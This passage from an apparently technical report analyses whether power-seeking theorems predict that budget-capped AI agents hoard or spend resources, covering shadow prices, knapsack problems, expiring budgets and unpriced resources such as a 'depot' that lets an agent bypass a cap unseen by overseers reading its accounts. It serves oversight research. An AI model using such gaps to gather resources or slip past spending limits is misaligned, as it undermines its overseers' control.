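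Money that can buy something still affects the repaired count. Suppose the agent could later pay its dollar to move from y to a third room, z. Saving would then lead to two possible final rooms and paying immediately to one, so saving would be optimal for 2/3 of budget-blind reward functions with independent rewards. This fraction would be the same whether the budget was measured in dollars or cents.

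### When the agent has other actions

The lemma compares two actions, but an action that beats one alternative may still lose to another. In an example derived for this report, an agent with one unit of budget is at a station it must leave. It can walk east for free along a lane to room p, walk west for free along a different lane to room r, or spend its unit on a ride straight to p. It can't stop in the lanes, but it can stay in either room forever.

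The two walks are mirror images, so the lemma gives a tie between them. But if p is the better room, the agent will usually prefer to ride there. Suppose the lanes and rooms have independent, identically distributed budget-blind rewards, and let γ approach 1:

- Walking west is optimal when r is better than p, which has probability 1/2.
- Riding is optimal when p is better than both r and the east lane, which has probability 1/3.
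- Walking east is optimal only when the east lane is better than p and p is better than r, which has probability 1/6.

Walking west is optimal three times as often as walking east, even though the two walks are symmetric. Swapping them would also turn the ride to p into a ride to r, and no ride to r is for sale.

Action a wins the full comparison if φ also maps every summed vector available through any third action to one available from (s, b) through some action. Suppose a′ is optimal under R and a isn't. Under φ·R, no third action can earn more than V_a′(R), the most the agent could earn from (s, b) under R. Action a earns at least that much by the first inequality in the lemma's proof, so a is optimal and a′ is not. Adding a ride to r at the same price would satisfy the condition, and each walk would then be optimal with probability 1/6 (all derived here).

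Turner and Tadepalli prove a more general result under the stricter condition that φ maps the agent's whole set of options onto itself. Their result covers sets of vectors in general, so all of it, including the odds of n to 1, applies directly to the summed vectors.

These conditions need to be checked after summing over the budget. Proposition 6.9 requires that the agent can't reach the same states through a third action. On pairs, the station meets this condition, because walking to p leads to (p, 1) and riding leads to (p, 0). With independent rewards on pairs, each of the three actions is optimal with probability 1/3 as γ approaches 1. But to an agent with a budget-blind goal, (p, 1) and (p, 0) are the same place, so the ride competes directly with the walk east.

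### Whether a count says anything about real agents

Even if we count the right reward functions, it isn't clear what we can infer from the count, because some functions in an orbit may be more likely goals than others. Turner and colleagues concede this in a footnote, but reply that without prior information we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking when the theorems' conditions hold. They accept that we do have prior information, because designers usually try to specify good reward functions, but suggest that it may still be hard to specify ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

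Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that this difficulty is what needs to be argued for. A theorem that assumes almost nothing about designers can show at most that they should use some judgment.

In his 2026 paper, Thorstad argues that we can learn little about what an agent will do from what it would do under permuted values. The most natural link between the two would be that an agent with harmless values could easily have ended up with a permuted version of them, but he thinks this is often false. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could not easily have had those values reversed. Adding blackmail and murder to the possible actions increases the number of permutations that favour a crime, but it doesn't make the person much more likely to commit one. Similarly, he argues, an agent with a reasonable capacity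 for moral learning and reasonably good training may be very unlikely to end up with most permutations of its values.

The objection is strongest against permutations of pairs. I find it hard to think of a training process or a user that would move a reward from "in x with no money" to "in y with 37 cents". Permuting places is often more realistic. Turner and Tadepalli point out that people could direct useful general agents to a range of tasks. A user may well want x today and y tomorrow, so for an agent like this, a count over places has some connection with the goals it will receive. The count still isn't a probability, since users may ask for x a hundred times as often as y.

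If the lemma applies, the count can show only that the environment and the cap give a′ no general advantage over a, since each goal that favours a′ has a counterpart that favours a. A developer who still expects the agent to choose a′ has to base that expectation on facts about the agent's goals.

### Who decides what counts as a state

Thorstad gives another example that bears directly on budgets. It replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. These states correspond to harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it over entering either of the ordinary rooms.

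Thorstad sees a dilemma here. If agents would tend to enter Dreamland, developers have an easy way to make them harmless. If they wouldn't, because they would see that its states are much alike and value them similarly, then counting states is a poor guide to their behaviour.

The 101 balances in room y are a small version of Dreamland. If we count only budget-blind functions, we accept the second half of the dilemma for balances, because states that differ only in money left over get the same reward. Counting can still be useful, but the result depends on a substantive assumption about which differences matter to the agent's goals. We have to defend the same assumption for places. If room x were two rooms, and an agent that paid could choose between them, paying would be optimal for 2/3 of budget-blind functions (derived here). Whether we should count it as two rooms depends on whether the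 goals we care about distinguish them.

Critics have made the related objection that the original theorems' results depend on a subjective choice of state space. In Pac-Man, we could describe the "game over" screen as a million different states that look the same to us. Dying would then lead to a huge number of outcomes, and most reward functions would favour it. The standard reply is that we aren't free to do this, because the agent's inputs and available actions, together with how the environment responds, determine the MDP. Whether an agent's inputs distinguish a million versions of "game over" is a factual question, and for an ordinary Pac-Man agent the answer is no. Critics can answer that somebody still chose those inputs. Defenders can accept this, because they only claim that once we know how an agent is built, we have no further choice about its states.

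I think the reply is right about which states exist. An agent that reads its balance in cents does have 101 possible balances, but that doesn't tell us whether its goals are likely to treat them as 101 unrelated outcomes. If we count every balance separately, letting the agent see and burn single cents raises the odds of saving from 2:1 to 101:1, which would be a very strange prediction about an agent whose task is to get into a room.

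Adding a record to the state can also make a tendency disappear. Suppose every state includes a complete log of the agent's choices, including those after shutdown, the agent always has the same number of actions, and the run lasts a fixed number of steps. Every first action then leads to a tree of possible logs with the same shape. When reward functions are defined on logged states, no first action can be optimal for more of them than another, and this includes the action that leads to shutdown (derived here). The log adds a vast number of reward functions that reward particular sequences of actions for their own sake, without changing what the agent can do in the world.

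A remaining budget is a very short log, since it records only the total cost of past actions. Adding the full log removes the majority of reward functions that favor avoiding shutdown, while adding the balance in the unit example creates a majority that favor saving. We can avoid both effects by starting with the goals we care about in the original environment and carrying them over unchanged to the larger one. For budgets, this gives exactly the budget-blind functions.

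### When goals do depend on the budget

Sometimes the balance matters to the goal, most clearly when an agent keeps its leftover budget for later tasks. A model of only the current task leaves out the value of that leftover budget. A developer can also make the balance matter deliberately by subtracting a penalty from the reward for each unit spent.

These goals still look very different from the typical member of an orbit over pairs. If the agent can leave extra money unused in later tasks, starting those tasks with more money can't make it worse off, so the value of the leftover budget should never fall as that budget grows. Permuting rewards over pairs ignores this and produces functions that give a higher reward for having 37 cents left than for having a dollar left.

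We can see what difference this makes by returning to the unit example (derived here). Suppose the rewards of x and y are independent draws from the uniform distribution on [0, 1], and an agent that finishes with its dollar unspent gets an extra w, where w is between 0 and 1. The agent pays only if x is better than y by more than w, which has probability (1 − w)²/2. Saving is therefore optimal with probability

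1 − (1 − w)²/2.

This is 1/2 when the dollar is worth nothing later, about 0.6 when w = 0.1, and 0.875 when w = 0.5. To match the 2/3 that the literal count gives in dollars, w would have to be about 0.18, and to match the 101/102 it gives in cents, about 0.86. The unit example gives no reason to choose either value, and dividing the dollar into cents doesn't change what it will buy later.

If we know what the later tasks are, it is better to include them in the original states. The goal can then be budget-blind again, and an unspent dollar matters because of what it lets the agent reach in those tasks. If we don't know the later tasks, we need an estimate of w, which we can't get from the power-seeking theorems.

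## Whether most objectives favour saving the budget

Under mild conditions, a capped agent is better off with more budget for every budget-blind reward function, and the proof takes a few lines. This result is easy to confuse with the claim that the agent will choose to keep the budget it has. That claim is often false, because an agent that keeps a unit of budget gives up whatever it could have gained by spending it.

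### An extra unit never hurts

We assume that the budget is a hard cap, that every state has an action that uses none of it, such as waiting, and that the agent can't take an action that requires more than the remaining budget.

**Dominance lemma (derived here).** For every budget-blind reward function R, every place s and every budget b,

V_R(s, b + 1) ≥ V_R(s, b).

This holds for every γ strictly between 0 and 1, and for average reward.

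To prove this, let π be an optimal policy for an agent that starts in s with b units. An agent that starts there with b + 1 units can set one unit aside and follow π with the rest, so that whenever it has b′ + 1 units left, it does what π prescribes for b′. It can afford these actions because the poorer agent can. Prices and transition probabilities depend on the place and the action but not on the balance, so both agents visit the same places at the same times with the same probabilities. R doesn't depend on the balance either, so they earn the same expected reward. The richer agent's optimal policy therefore earns at least as much as the poorer agent's.

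An extra unit of budget never lowers the optimal value for any budget-blind reward function, so POWER never falls when the budget rises, whichever distribution of these reward functions we average over. This is much stronger than a result about a majority of reward functions, and the argument uses no orbits or swaps.

In economics, Dizdar, Gershkov and Moldovanu (2009) use the same argument in *Revenue Maximization in the Dynamic Knapsack Problem* for a seller with a fixed capacity and a deadline who deals with buyers one at a time. They note that "a simple duplication argument" shows the seller's best expected revenue never falls as capacity grows. *Heuristic Policies for Stochastic Knapsack Problem with Time-Varying Random Demand* (2018) treats this result as obvious.

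The philosopher Christian Tarsney proves a more general version in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He defines an agent as having at least as much power in one situation as in a second if, in the first, it can bring about every probability distribution over final outcomes that it could bring about in the second. An agent with randomly generated goals is then at least as likely to choose the first situation as the second. If the first also offers additional distributions, and the agent breaks ties at random, it is strictly more likely to choose the first.

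The corridor shows how weak this preference can be. Suppose an agent at L has one unit left and someone offers it a second. The second unit lets it reach the far end of the corridor, so it helps only if the far end is the best of the three places, which is true for 1/3 of reward draws. For those draws the average gain is 1/4 with uniform rewards at γ = 1, and for the rest it is zero. If the agent tosses a coin when it is indifferent, it accepts the unit with probability 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 (derived here).

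Tarsney also identifies a stronger condition, under which every agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes strictly prefers the more powerful situation. The new situation has to extend what the agent can do in every direction. Tarsney suggests that all-purpose resources such as money might do this, but admits that this is quite a bit of an idealization. For a capped agent, an extra unit of budget can't meet the condition if the agent can already settle in some room for certain, because an agent whose reward function ranks that room highest gains nothing from the unit in the long run (derived here).

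The lemma also depends on the rule about actions that exceed the remaining budget. It can fail if the agent can attempt such an action and doing so puts it in the halt state H for ever. If R gives 1 in H and 0 elsewhere, an agent in (M, 0) can halt at once and earn γ/(1 − γ). An agent in (M, 2) must first make two moves to use up its budget, so it earns only γ³/(1 − γ) (derived here). It can't imitate the agent in (M, 0), because the same attempt is an ordinary move when the budget covers it.

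### Why an agent may still spend

The lemma only compares two balances in the same place, but a real decision is usually between one place with more budget and another with less.

Comparing POWER doesn't establish whether most objectives favour saving the budget either, as Turner and colleagues' detour example shows. They also prove a version for orbits, in which an action can lead to at least as much POWER for most reward distributions without being at least as likely to be optimal for most of them.

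A budget can produce the same kind of detour, with the same numbers (derived here). An agent with one unit of budget starts in a hall that it must leave. It can move to room x without spending the unit, or spend it to go to room y. From x, it can still spend the unit to move to y. Moving from y to a third room, z, requires no budget. The agent can stay in any room. Each room's reward is drawn independently from a uniform distribution and does not depend on the remaining budget.

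If the agent saves, it arrives in x with one unit and three rooms within reach, so its POWER at γ = 1 is 3/4. If it pays, it arrives in y with nothing and two rooms within reach, so its POWER is 2/3. Saving gives the agent more POWER, but it is the better choice only if x is the best room, which has probability 1/3. If y or z is best, the agent must eventually pay to move to y, and going through x only delays this. As γ approaches 1, paying immediately is therefore optimal with probability 2/3.

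The two measures disagree because they treat the size of the agent's loss differently. If x is the best room, an agent that pays loses reward at every later step, whereas if y or z is best, saving only delays the agent. POWER at γ = 1 accounts for the size of the permanent loss and ignores the delay, while the probability of being optimal counts every reward function once, however much reward is at stake. Turner and colleagues describe the contrast as one between a mean and a "median".

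This example depends on the agent caring at least a little about delay. An agent that cared only about average reward would lose nothing by walking to x first, whatever its goal. Saving would therefore always be among its best choices, although it would tie with paying for 2/3 of reward functions.

Turner and colleagues point out that the two measures agree at a fork, where two actions lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other. They think such forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible. In a budget-augmented MDP, every action that spends budget is irreversible, but the choice between spending and saving isn't necessarily a fork, because the two often lead to some of the same rooms, as they do here.

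### Identical regions at different prices

In one kind of choice, at least half of objectives do favour saving, in a sense made precise below. Suppose two actions lead into separate regions that the agent can't leave, and the regions have the same layout, transition probabilities and prices. The only difference is that one action costs more. After the cheaper action, the agent can copy anything it could have done after the more expensive one, state for state, with budget left over. The copy lemma then applies, with a swap that exchanges the two regions. If these are the agent's only two actions, at least half of every orbit of budget-blind reward functions favours the cheaper one, ties aside (derived here).

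The size of the majority depends on whether the price difference matters later. Suppose each region is a wing with one free room and one room that costs 2 units. The door to the left wing is free, and the door to the right wing costs 1. The agent must leave the hall and can settle only in the rooms. Rewards are independent and identically distributed, and γ = 1. All figures are derived here.

With 2 units, the agent can reach both rooms on the left but only the free room on the right, because it has 1 unit left after paying at the door. The free door is therefore optimal for 2/3 of reward functions. With 3 units, the agent can reach both rooms in either wing, and with 1 unit, it can reach only the free room in either wing. In both cases the free door is optimal for only 1/2 of reward functions, because the money saved at the door doesn't let the agent reach any more rooms.

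Even with 2 units, only 1/3 of reward functions lead the agent to finish with its whole budget unspent. The free door is optimal when either of the left-hand rooms is best, which is true for 2/3 of reward functions. In half of those cases the best room costs 2 units, so the agent saves at the door and then spends everything on the room. An overseer who watched only the first move would count these cases as saving too.

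### Two doors

If the regions differ, most objectives can favour spending. In this example, derived here, the agent again starts in a hall that it must leave. The left door is free and leads to two free rooms. The right door costs 1 unit and leads to one free room and four rooms that cost 2 units each. The agent can't go back through either door, and it can settle only in a room. Rewards are budget-blind, independent and identically distributed, and γ = 1.

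The best plan is to go to the best room within reach. If m rooms are within reach on the left and n on the right, the right door is optimal with probability n/(m + n).

| Starting budget | Rooms within reach on the left | Rooms within reach on the right | Share for which right is optimal | POWER of the start (uniform rewards) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | none | 0 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
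| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| 3 or more | 2 | 5 | 5/7 | 7/8 |

Spending keeps more options open for an agent with 3 units. The right side contains copies of both left-hand rooms and three more rooms, so the copy lemma favours the right door in every orbit. With 1 or 2 units, the left side contains copies of the right-hand rooms, so the lemma favours the left door. If a developer raises the cap from 2 units to 3, the majority of objectives switches from saving to spending, although the agent's possible objectives stay the same.

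These shares don't depend on the size of the unit, unlike the majority for saving in the unit example, which grew as the units got smaller. If we divide each unit into a hundred cents and convert the prices to cents, an agent that starts with 300 cents can still reach two rooms on the left and five on the right, so 5/7 of budget-blind reward functions still favour the right door.

With exactly 3 units, 4/7 of reward functions lead the agent to spend its whole budget, 1/7 to spend 1 unit, and 2/7 to spend nothing. With 10 units, the same shares lead it to spend 3, 1 and 0 units, so it always finishes with at least 7. This large balance is not evidence about the agent's goals, since the agent has nothing left that it wants to buy.

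### When counting gives no answer

In the two-door example, we can always tell which side gives the agent more choices, because the agent can pick any room it can reach and be sure of getting it. When the outcome involves chance, two options may give the agent different kinds of influence, with neither containing a copy of the other.

Tarsney uses a similar case to prove that power leaves some options unranked. This version has three outcomes and adds a budget. A draw will permanently assign the agent to one of three rooms. The agent has one unit to spend. It can spend the unit now to give a room of its choice probability 3/5 and each of the others probability 1/5. Or it can save the unit until just before the draw, then spend it to rule out one room, leaving each of the other two with probability 1/2.

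Suppose the agent gives reward 1 to two of the rooms and 0 to the third. With the veto it can rule out the bad room, so its expected reward is 1, compared with 4/5 under the weighted draw. If it instead gives reward 1 to one room and 0 to the other two, its expected reward is 3/5 with the weighted draw and 1/2 with the veto. Tarsney calls the first kind of agent "easy to please" and the second "hard to please".

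Permuting the rooms does not change which choice a reward function favours, so all three reward functions in the first orbit favour holding the unit and all three in the second favour spending it. For "most" reward functions to favour a choice, a majority must favour it in every orbit, and neither choice meets that condition.

Whether most objectives favour saving the budget can depend on how the objectives are distributed. Suppose the best room is worth 1, the worst 0 and the third m. Holding the unit gives (1 + m)/2 and spending it gives (3 + m)/5, so holding is better when m is above 1/3. If the three rewards are independent and uniform before being rescaled to this range, the probability that holding is better is 2/3. If they are instead independent and exponential, so that very high values are possible but rare, the probability is exactly 1/2 (both derived here). In the two-door example,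 the 5/7 figure is the same for every continuous distribution because it depends only on which room is best.

Whether an agent will save can depend on how its rewards are spaced, even if we know nothing about which outcomes it prefers. Tarsney concludes that predictions in such cases can require fairly substantive information about the process that generates the agent's goals. I think budgets will often produce such cases, because a reserve mostly helps avoid bad outcomes, while money spent early often improves the odds of one particular good outcome.

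### The shadow price

For a single reward function we can say exactly when it is optimal to spend. The shadow price is the optimal value that the agent loses when its remaining budget falls by one unit:

λ(s, b) = V_R(s, b) − V_R(s, b − 1).

By the dominance lemma it is never negative for a budget-blind reward function.

Suppose the agent has b units and can either move to s₀ for free or pay one unit to move to s₁. Paying is better when V_R(s₁, b − 1) > V_R(s₀, b). If we subtract both sides from V_R(s₁, b) and rearrange, this becomes

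V_R(s₁, b) − V_R(s₀, b) > λ(s₁, b).

The left-hand side is the gain from the move, which is how much better off the agent would be in s₁ than in s₀ if both moves were free. The right-hand side is the shadow price of the unit in the state the agent is moving to. The agent should spend the unit when the gain exceeds the shadow price (derived here from the standard optimality condition). If the move uses several units, the agent compares the gain with the sum of their shadow prices.

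The right-hand door always costs 1 unit, but its shadow price depends on the agent's budget. An agent with 3 units can go through it and still enter any room on the other side, so the shadow price is zero. An agent with 2 units would have 1 left, which isn't enough for any of the four rooms that cost 2. With uniform rewards, the shadow price then averages 5/6 − 1/2 = 1/3 (derived here). This is why most objectives favour one choice with 3 units and the other with 2.

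The shadow price need not fall steadily as the budget grows, so the poorest agents need not be the most careful. The POWER column in the two-door table shows this. On average, the first unit adds 1/12 to what an agent can get from the start, the second adds nothing, and the third adds 1/8. The third unit adds the most because it brings the four expensive rooms within reach.

The same thing happens in the economic models. Dizdar and colleagues report that when all buyers want the same amount, revenue is concave in capacity, so each extra unit adds no more revenue than the one before. Earlier researchers found examples in which total value is not concave in capacity when buyers want different amounts. An agent whose purchases vary in size may therefore be most reluctant to spend when it has just enough for something large, and less reluctant when it has slightly less.

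### Offers that arrive one at a time

So far the agent has known all its options in advance. Saving is more interesting when the agent doesn't know what will come up later. Suppose it has one unit and will see three offers in turn. Each costs one unit, and its value is an independent draw from the uniform distribution on [0, 1]. The agent must accept or decline each offer before it sees the next, and a unit left at the end is worth nothing. The total reward counts without discounting. (A finite MDP needs a finite list of possible values, but a fine grid gives nearly the same answers.)

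We work backwards from the last offer (derived here). The agent should accept any value there, because the unit is about to become worthless, so before seeing that offer it expects 0.5. It should therefore accept the second offer only if its value is above 0.5. Half the time it accepts and gets 0.75 on average, and half the time it declines and expects 0.5, so the unit is worth 0.625 before the second offer. The agent should therefore accept the first offer only if its value is above 0.625.

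The table gives the lowest value the agent should accept for spending a unit, which equals what that unit would be worth if saved (derived here). This minimum is lower when the agent has more units.

| Units left | Three offers left | Two offers left | Last offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent with at least as many units as offers should accept every offer. With one unit and ten offers left, it should decline about 85 percent of offers (derived here). It declines them to wait for a better one, and it is certain to have spent the unit by the last offer.

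This behaviour is the same for every reward function in an orbit. Suppose there are ten kinds of offer, each equally likely to arrive, and a reward function gives each kind a different positive value. Permuting the values among the kinds changes which offers the agent prefers, but not the thresholds or the chance that it declines the first offer (derived here). So under every reward function in the orbit, the agent is selective at first but does not keep the unit to the end.

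Operations researchers have studied such problems for decades as the dynamic and stochastic knapsack problem. In *The Dynamic and Stochastic Knapsack Problem with Deadlines*, objects of random weight and reward arrive over time, and the decision maker accepts or rejects each one within a fixed capacity and a fixed time. *The Dynamic and Stochastic Knapsack Problem with Random Sized Items* proves that one version has an optimal policy based on an easily computed threshold for accepting demands. Dizdar and colleagues derive a pricing rule with the same structure. Their seller sets the price for w units so that the marginal gain from a sale equals the units' shadow price, R*(c) − R*(c − w), where R*(c) is the best expected revenue from later periods with capacity c.

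The threshold can also apply to how much of the budget an item uses. *Logarithmic regret in the dynamic and stochastic knapsack problem with equal rewards* (2018) studies items that are all worth the same but use different amounts of capacity. The decision maker accepts light items and rejects heavy ones, with a threshold that depends on the remaining capacity and time. An agent like this may reject an item that it wants and has room for, purely because the item would use too large a share of its remaining capacity.

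In some budget problems, the remaining budget doesn't capture everything about past spending that matters for later decisions. *Mixed-Integer Linear Programming Approximations for the Stochastic Knapsack* (2025) describes a decision maker who learns an item's weight only after deciding whether to include it. The state consists of the position in the sequence, the remaining capacity and the weights of earlier items, because earlier weights may help to predict later ones. A budget-augmented MDP can handle this only if the original state already contains that information.

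### Budgets that expire

The thresholds fall to zero because the budget expires. If people behave roughly this way, organisations with expiring budgets should accept worse projects as the deadline approaches. Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, tested this on procurement by the US federal government, where many budgets expire at the end of the fiscal year. They found that spending in the last week was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. At that rate, the last week accounts for almost 9 percent of annual spending, compared with about 2 percent under even spending (derived here). Year-end information technology projects also had substantially lower quality ratings. In an earlier version, Liebman and Mahoney (2013) reported that these projects were 2.2 to 5.6 times more likely to score below the central value on the rating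 scale.

The three-offer example predicts the fall in quality. Accepted offers have an average value of about 0.81 in the first round, 0.75 in the second and 0.5 in the third. But the example doesn't predict a rush, because the agent spends its unit in the first round with probability 0.375 and in each of the other two with probability 0.3125 (derived here).

Spending can rush into the last round when the agent has a reason to hold a reserve. Suppose an agent has one unit to spend over ten rounds. Each round has a 5 percent chance of an emergency, and dealing with it is worth 1. Otherwise the agent can fund an ordinary project worth 0.1. Even with only one round left after the current one, keeping the unit is worth 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145, which is more than 0.1, so the agent should decline every ordinary project until the last round. It still has its unit then if no emergency has occurred,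 which has probability 0.95⁹, or about 63 percent, and it spends the unit on whatever is available. Expected spending in the last round is about 15 times the average for the other nine rounds, and most of it goes to ordinary projects (derived here).

All of these agents value an unspent unit at zero once the last round is over, but an overseer who looked at the accounts after nine rounds might well conclude that most of them were hoarding. A balance that stays high in the middle of a run is therefore weak evidence that the agent wants to keep the money.

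People in federal agencies may have other reasons to spend at the end of the year, such as a worry that an unspent balance will lead to a smaller budget next year. Comparing agencies under different rules would help to separate these motives, but Liebman and Mahoney found only one that could carry over unused funds for information technology projects. That agency showed neither a year-end spike in spending on these projects nor a drop in their quality, as the shadow price would lead us to expect, but it is hard to infer much from one agency. In the 2013 version of their paper, they also calibrated a model of spending over time, in which letting funds roll over raised welfare by up to 13 percent.

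*The Dynamic and Stochastic Knapsack Problem* (1998) similarly allows a final reward for leftover budget, which may depend on how much remains. In the three-offer example, if a unit left at the end is worth 0.5, the thresholds rise from 0.625, 0.5 and 0 to about 0.695, 0.625 and 0.5. The agent then finishes with its unit unspent about 22 percent of the time instead of never (derived here).

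## Unpriced resources and options that spending does not measure

So far the agent has had to choose between spending a unit of budget and keeping it, but sometimes it can get the same thing without using any budget. A cap on paid tool calls, for example, probably doesn't count saved passwords, stored results or help from other agents. An unpriced resource is anything that widens what the agent can reach but isn't counted by the cost function. These resources matter a great deal under a hard cap, because in the long run the agent can take only actions that use no budget.

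### What the agent can keep doing

**Free-recurrence lemma (derived here).** Suppose the cap is hard, costs are whole numbers and nothing refills the budget. Then, with probability 1, the remaining budget eventually stops changing, and every action the agent takes infinitely often is free.

The proof uses the fact that the budget can fall at most B times in any run. Because the model has finitely many places and actions, every action that can use budget does so with at least some fixed positive probability. If the agent took such actions infinitely often, the budget would almost surely fall infinitely often, which is impossible.

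The average-reward theorems, such as Theorem 6.13, compare the long-run shares of time an agent can spend in each state. Under a hard cap, all of these shares come from behaviour that uses no budget. We can find them by deleting every action that could use budget and working out what the agent could do for ever in the model that remains. The budget affects only which of these routines the agent can reach, and with what probability.

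Raising the cap therefore never gives the agent a new routine at γ = 1, though it may bring existing ones within reach. Once the budget is large enough for the agent to reach any of them with certainty, raising it further makes no difference. Under a hard cap, the agent also can't stay forever in a room that uses up budget at every step. If each step there uses one unit, a budget of a million lasts a million steps, which is a vanishing share of an endless run. An agent that maximises average reward will ignore that room even if its reward is a thousand times that of any room that uses no budget.

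A discounting agent will not ignore a room that it can rent only temporarily. At γ = 0.99, renting the room for the first 100 steps yields about 63 percent of the discounted reward from staying for ever (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, derived here). The lemma is most informative when the budget runs out well before the agent's effective horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. It also requires a hard cap, because an agent can keep spending for ever if the cap limits only expected or discounted costs, or if the budget refills.

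### The depot

In an example derived for this report, an agent starts in a hall and can settle in any of five rooms. One room is free to enter and the other four cost 1 unit each. The agent can also walk to a depot for free and pick up keys that make every room free to enter. It can't settle in the hall or the depot, and it can't leave a room once it enters. Rewards are budget-blind and drawn independently from one continuous distribution, and γ = 1.

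With a budget of 1, the agent can go straight to whichever room is best under its objective. No objective requires visiting the depot, although going there loses nothing at γ = 1. With a budget of 0, the agent can enter only the free room directly. With probability 4/5, one of the other four rooms is best, and the agent must first fetch the keys from the depot. Cutting the budget from 1 to 0 therefore leaves every room reachable but makes the detour strictly better for those objectives.

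The average-reward theorems usually don't determine the agent's route, but with no budget the route is clear because every path to four of the rooms goes through the depot. In every orbit with five different room rewards, exactly four times as many members require going through the depot as don't.

If the four rooms cost 1, 2, 3 and 4 units instead, the depot becomes more attractive step by step as the cap falls. The last column assumes uniform rewards.

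| Budget | Rooms within reach without the depot | Share that gain from the depot | POWER if the depot is closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 5/6 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/5 | 4/5 |
| 2 | 3 | 2/5 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 2 | 3/5 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 1 | 4/5 | 1/2 |

While the depot is open, the cap changes the agent's route but not what it can achieve, so the agent's POWER in the hall is 5/6 at every budget.

Tightening a cap has this effect when the unpriced resource can replace budget, but it can have the opposite effect when the agent needs some budget to use the resource. Suppose the four rooms cost 2 units each and the depot gives out vouchers that halve the price. An agent with 2 units doesn't need a voucher, and an agent with none can't use one. With exactly 1 unit, the agent can enter a room only with a voucher, and 4/5 of objectives gain from going to the depot (derived here). Cutting the cap from 2 to 1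 therefore makes the depot attractive, and cutting it from 1 to 0 removes the reason to go there.

Discounting weakens the incentive to visit the depot, because the detour takes an extra step. With the original depot and a budget of 0, suppose the hall and the depot give no reward and the rooms' rewards are uniform on [0, 1]. If the free room has reward r, entering it is worth γr/(1 − γ). If M is the highest reward among the other four rooms, going to the best of them through the depot is worth γ²M/(1 − γ). The agent therefore makes the detour when r < γM, which has probability γE[M] = 4γ/5, or 0.72 at γ = 0.9. If the detour took k extra steps, the probability would be 4γ^k/5, so at γ = 0.99 a detour of 50 extra steps would be worthwhile for about 48 percent of objectives (all derived here).

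With discounting, some agents also visit the depot for its own reward. If that reward is a sixth independent draw from the same distribution, an agent with one unit goes to the depot whenever it is more rewarding than every room. This has probability 1/6 for every γ strictly between 0 and 1 (derived here).

These calculations all require the model to include the depot. Without it, an agent with no budget appears to have one end state and a POWER of 1/2, and there is nothing to compare using the theorems. The theorems would still hold for that model, but it would misrepresent the environment. A developer could easily make this error, since someone who forgot to price a resource may well have forgotten to model it too.

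### What the spending records miss

An overseer who reads only an agent's accounts can't tell whether the agent has gained or lost options. The table shows the possible first moves in the original depot example, with uniform rewards and γ = 1 (derived here).

| First move | Units spent | POWER afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the free room | 0 | 1/2 |
| Pay to enter another room | 1 | 1/2 |
| Walk to the depot | 0 | 5/6 |

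With a budget of 0, the agent can make only the first and third moves. Both are free, but one leaves a single room within reach and the other leaves five, so no formula that uses only the amounts spent can distinguish them. With a budget of 1, an agent that spends money ends up with less POWER than one that walks to the depot for free.

This is consistent with the dominance lemma, which only compares budgets in the same place. The accounts don't record the place. An overseer with an accurate model can calculate POWER from recorded values of the place and the remaining budget, but the calculation will be wrong if the recorded state omits the keys.

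### When a cap does limit options

A cap can limit options if the agent has to pay to leave its surroundings. Suppose the environment consists of regions, and the agent can reach at most m end states without leaving the region it is in. Each region has at most K exits. Every exit leads to a single region and costs at least 1 unit. An agent with a budget of B can then reach at most

m(1 + K + K² + … + K^B)

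end states (derived here). It can use at most B exits. There is one way to use no exits, at most K ways to use one, at most K² ways to use two in a row, and so on. Each of these sequences leads to one region, where the agent can reach at most m end states.

With m = 2 and K = 3, the bound is 2 end states for a budget of 0, 8 for a budget of 1, 26 for a budget of 2 and 80 for a budget of 3. If the agent must eventually settle in an end state, POWER with uniform rewards at γ = 1 is at most 2/3, 8/9, 26/27 and 80/81, respectively. The bound grows so quickly that it gives little information about large budgets. With a budget of 10, it allows 177,146 end states.

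The actual limit can be much lower, because different routes often lead to the same region. If the regions are squares on a large grid, with an exit on every side, an agent with 10 units can reach at most 221 of them. The formula with K = 4 gives a limit of 1,398,101, because it counts each sequence of exits separately (derived here).

The bound requires every exit to have a price. If a free exit connects two regions, we must merge them and recount, which may raise both m and K. In the depot example, everything is one region for an agent with no budget, and m is 5. If walking to the depot cost 1 unit, that agent could reach only the free room, and m would be 1. So before relying on a cap, a developer should find out how much the agent can reach for free, since no cap reduces that.

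Even a tight bound only reduces the number of options and doesn't remove the tendency that the theorems describe. If a capped agent can reach 26 end states, 20 through one door and 6 through another, and rewards are independent and identically distributed, the first door is still the better choice for 20/26 of objectives at γ = 1 (derived here).

### A theorem about collecting resources

Turner and colleagues left resources out of their 2021 theorems. An earlier paper, *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), focuses on resources and proves that an agent will often take them from parts of the world whose condition doesn't matter to it.

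Their universe consists of separate regions, each with its own state. The resource accounting works as follows:

- At each step the agent holds a pool of resources and assigns some of them to each region. It can't assign the same resource to two regions at once.
- The resources in a region determine which actions the agent can take there. It can always halt, which needs none.
- Each action changes the state of the region and returns resources to the agent. It may return fewer than the agent put in, the same ones, or additional ones.
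- The next pool consists of everything the agent held back and everything that came back.

The agent's utility is the undiscounted sum of the values it assigns to the regions' final states. Resources can include technology, such as a machine that an action requires, or whatever the agent needs to travel to a distant region.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan within one region a "cheap lunch" if every step returns at least the resources it used and some step produces new ones. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to build but later supply more than that. A "free lunch" is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start. If the agent is indifferent to a region that offers a free lunch, some optimal strategy takes resources from it. They prove this by adding the free lunch to an optimal strategy and showing that this does no harm elsewhere.

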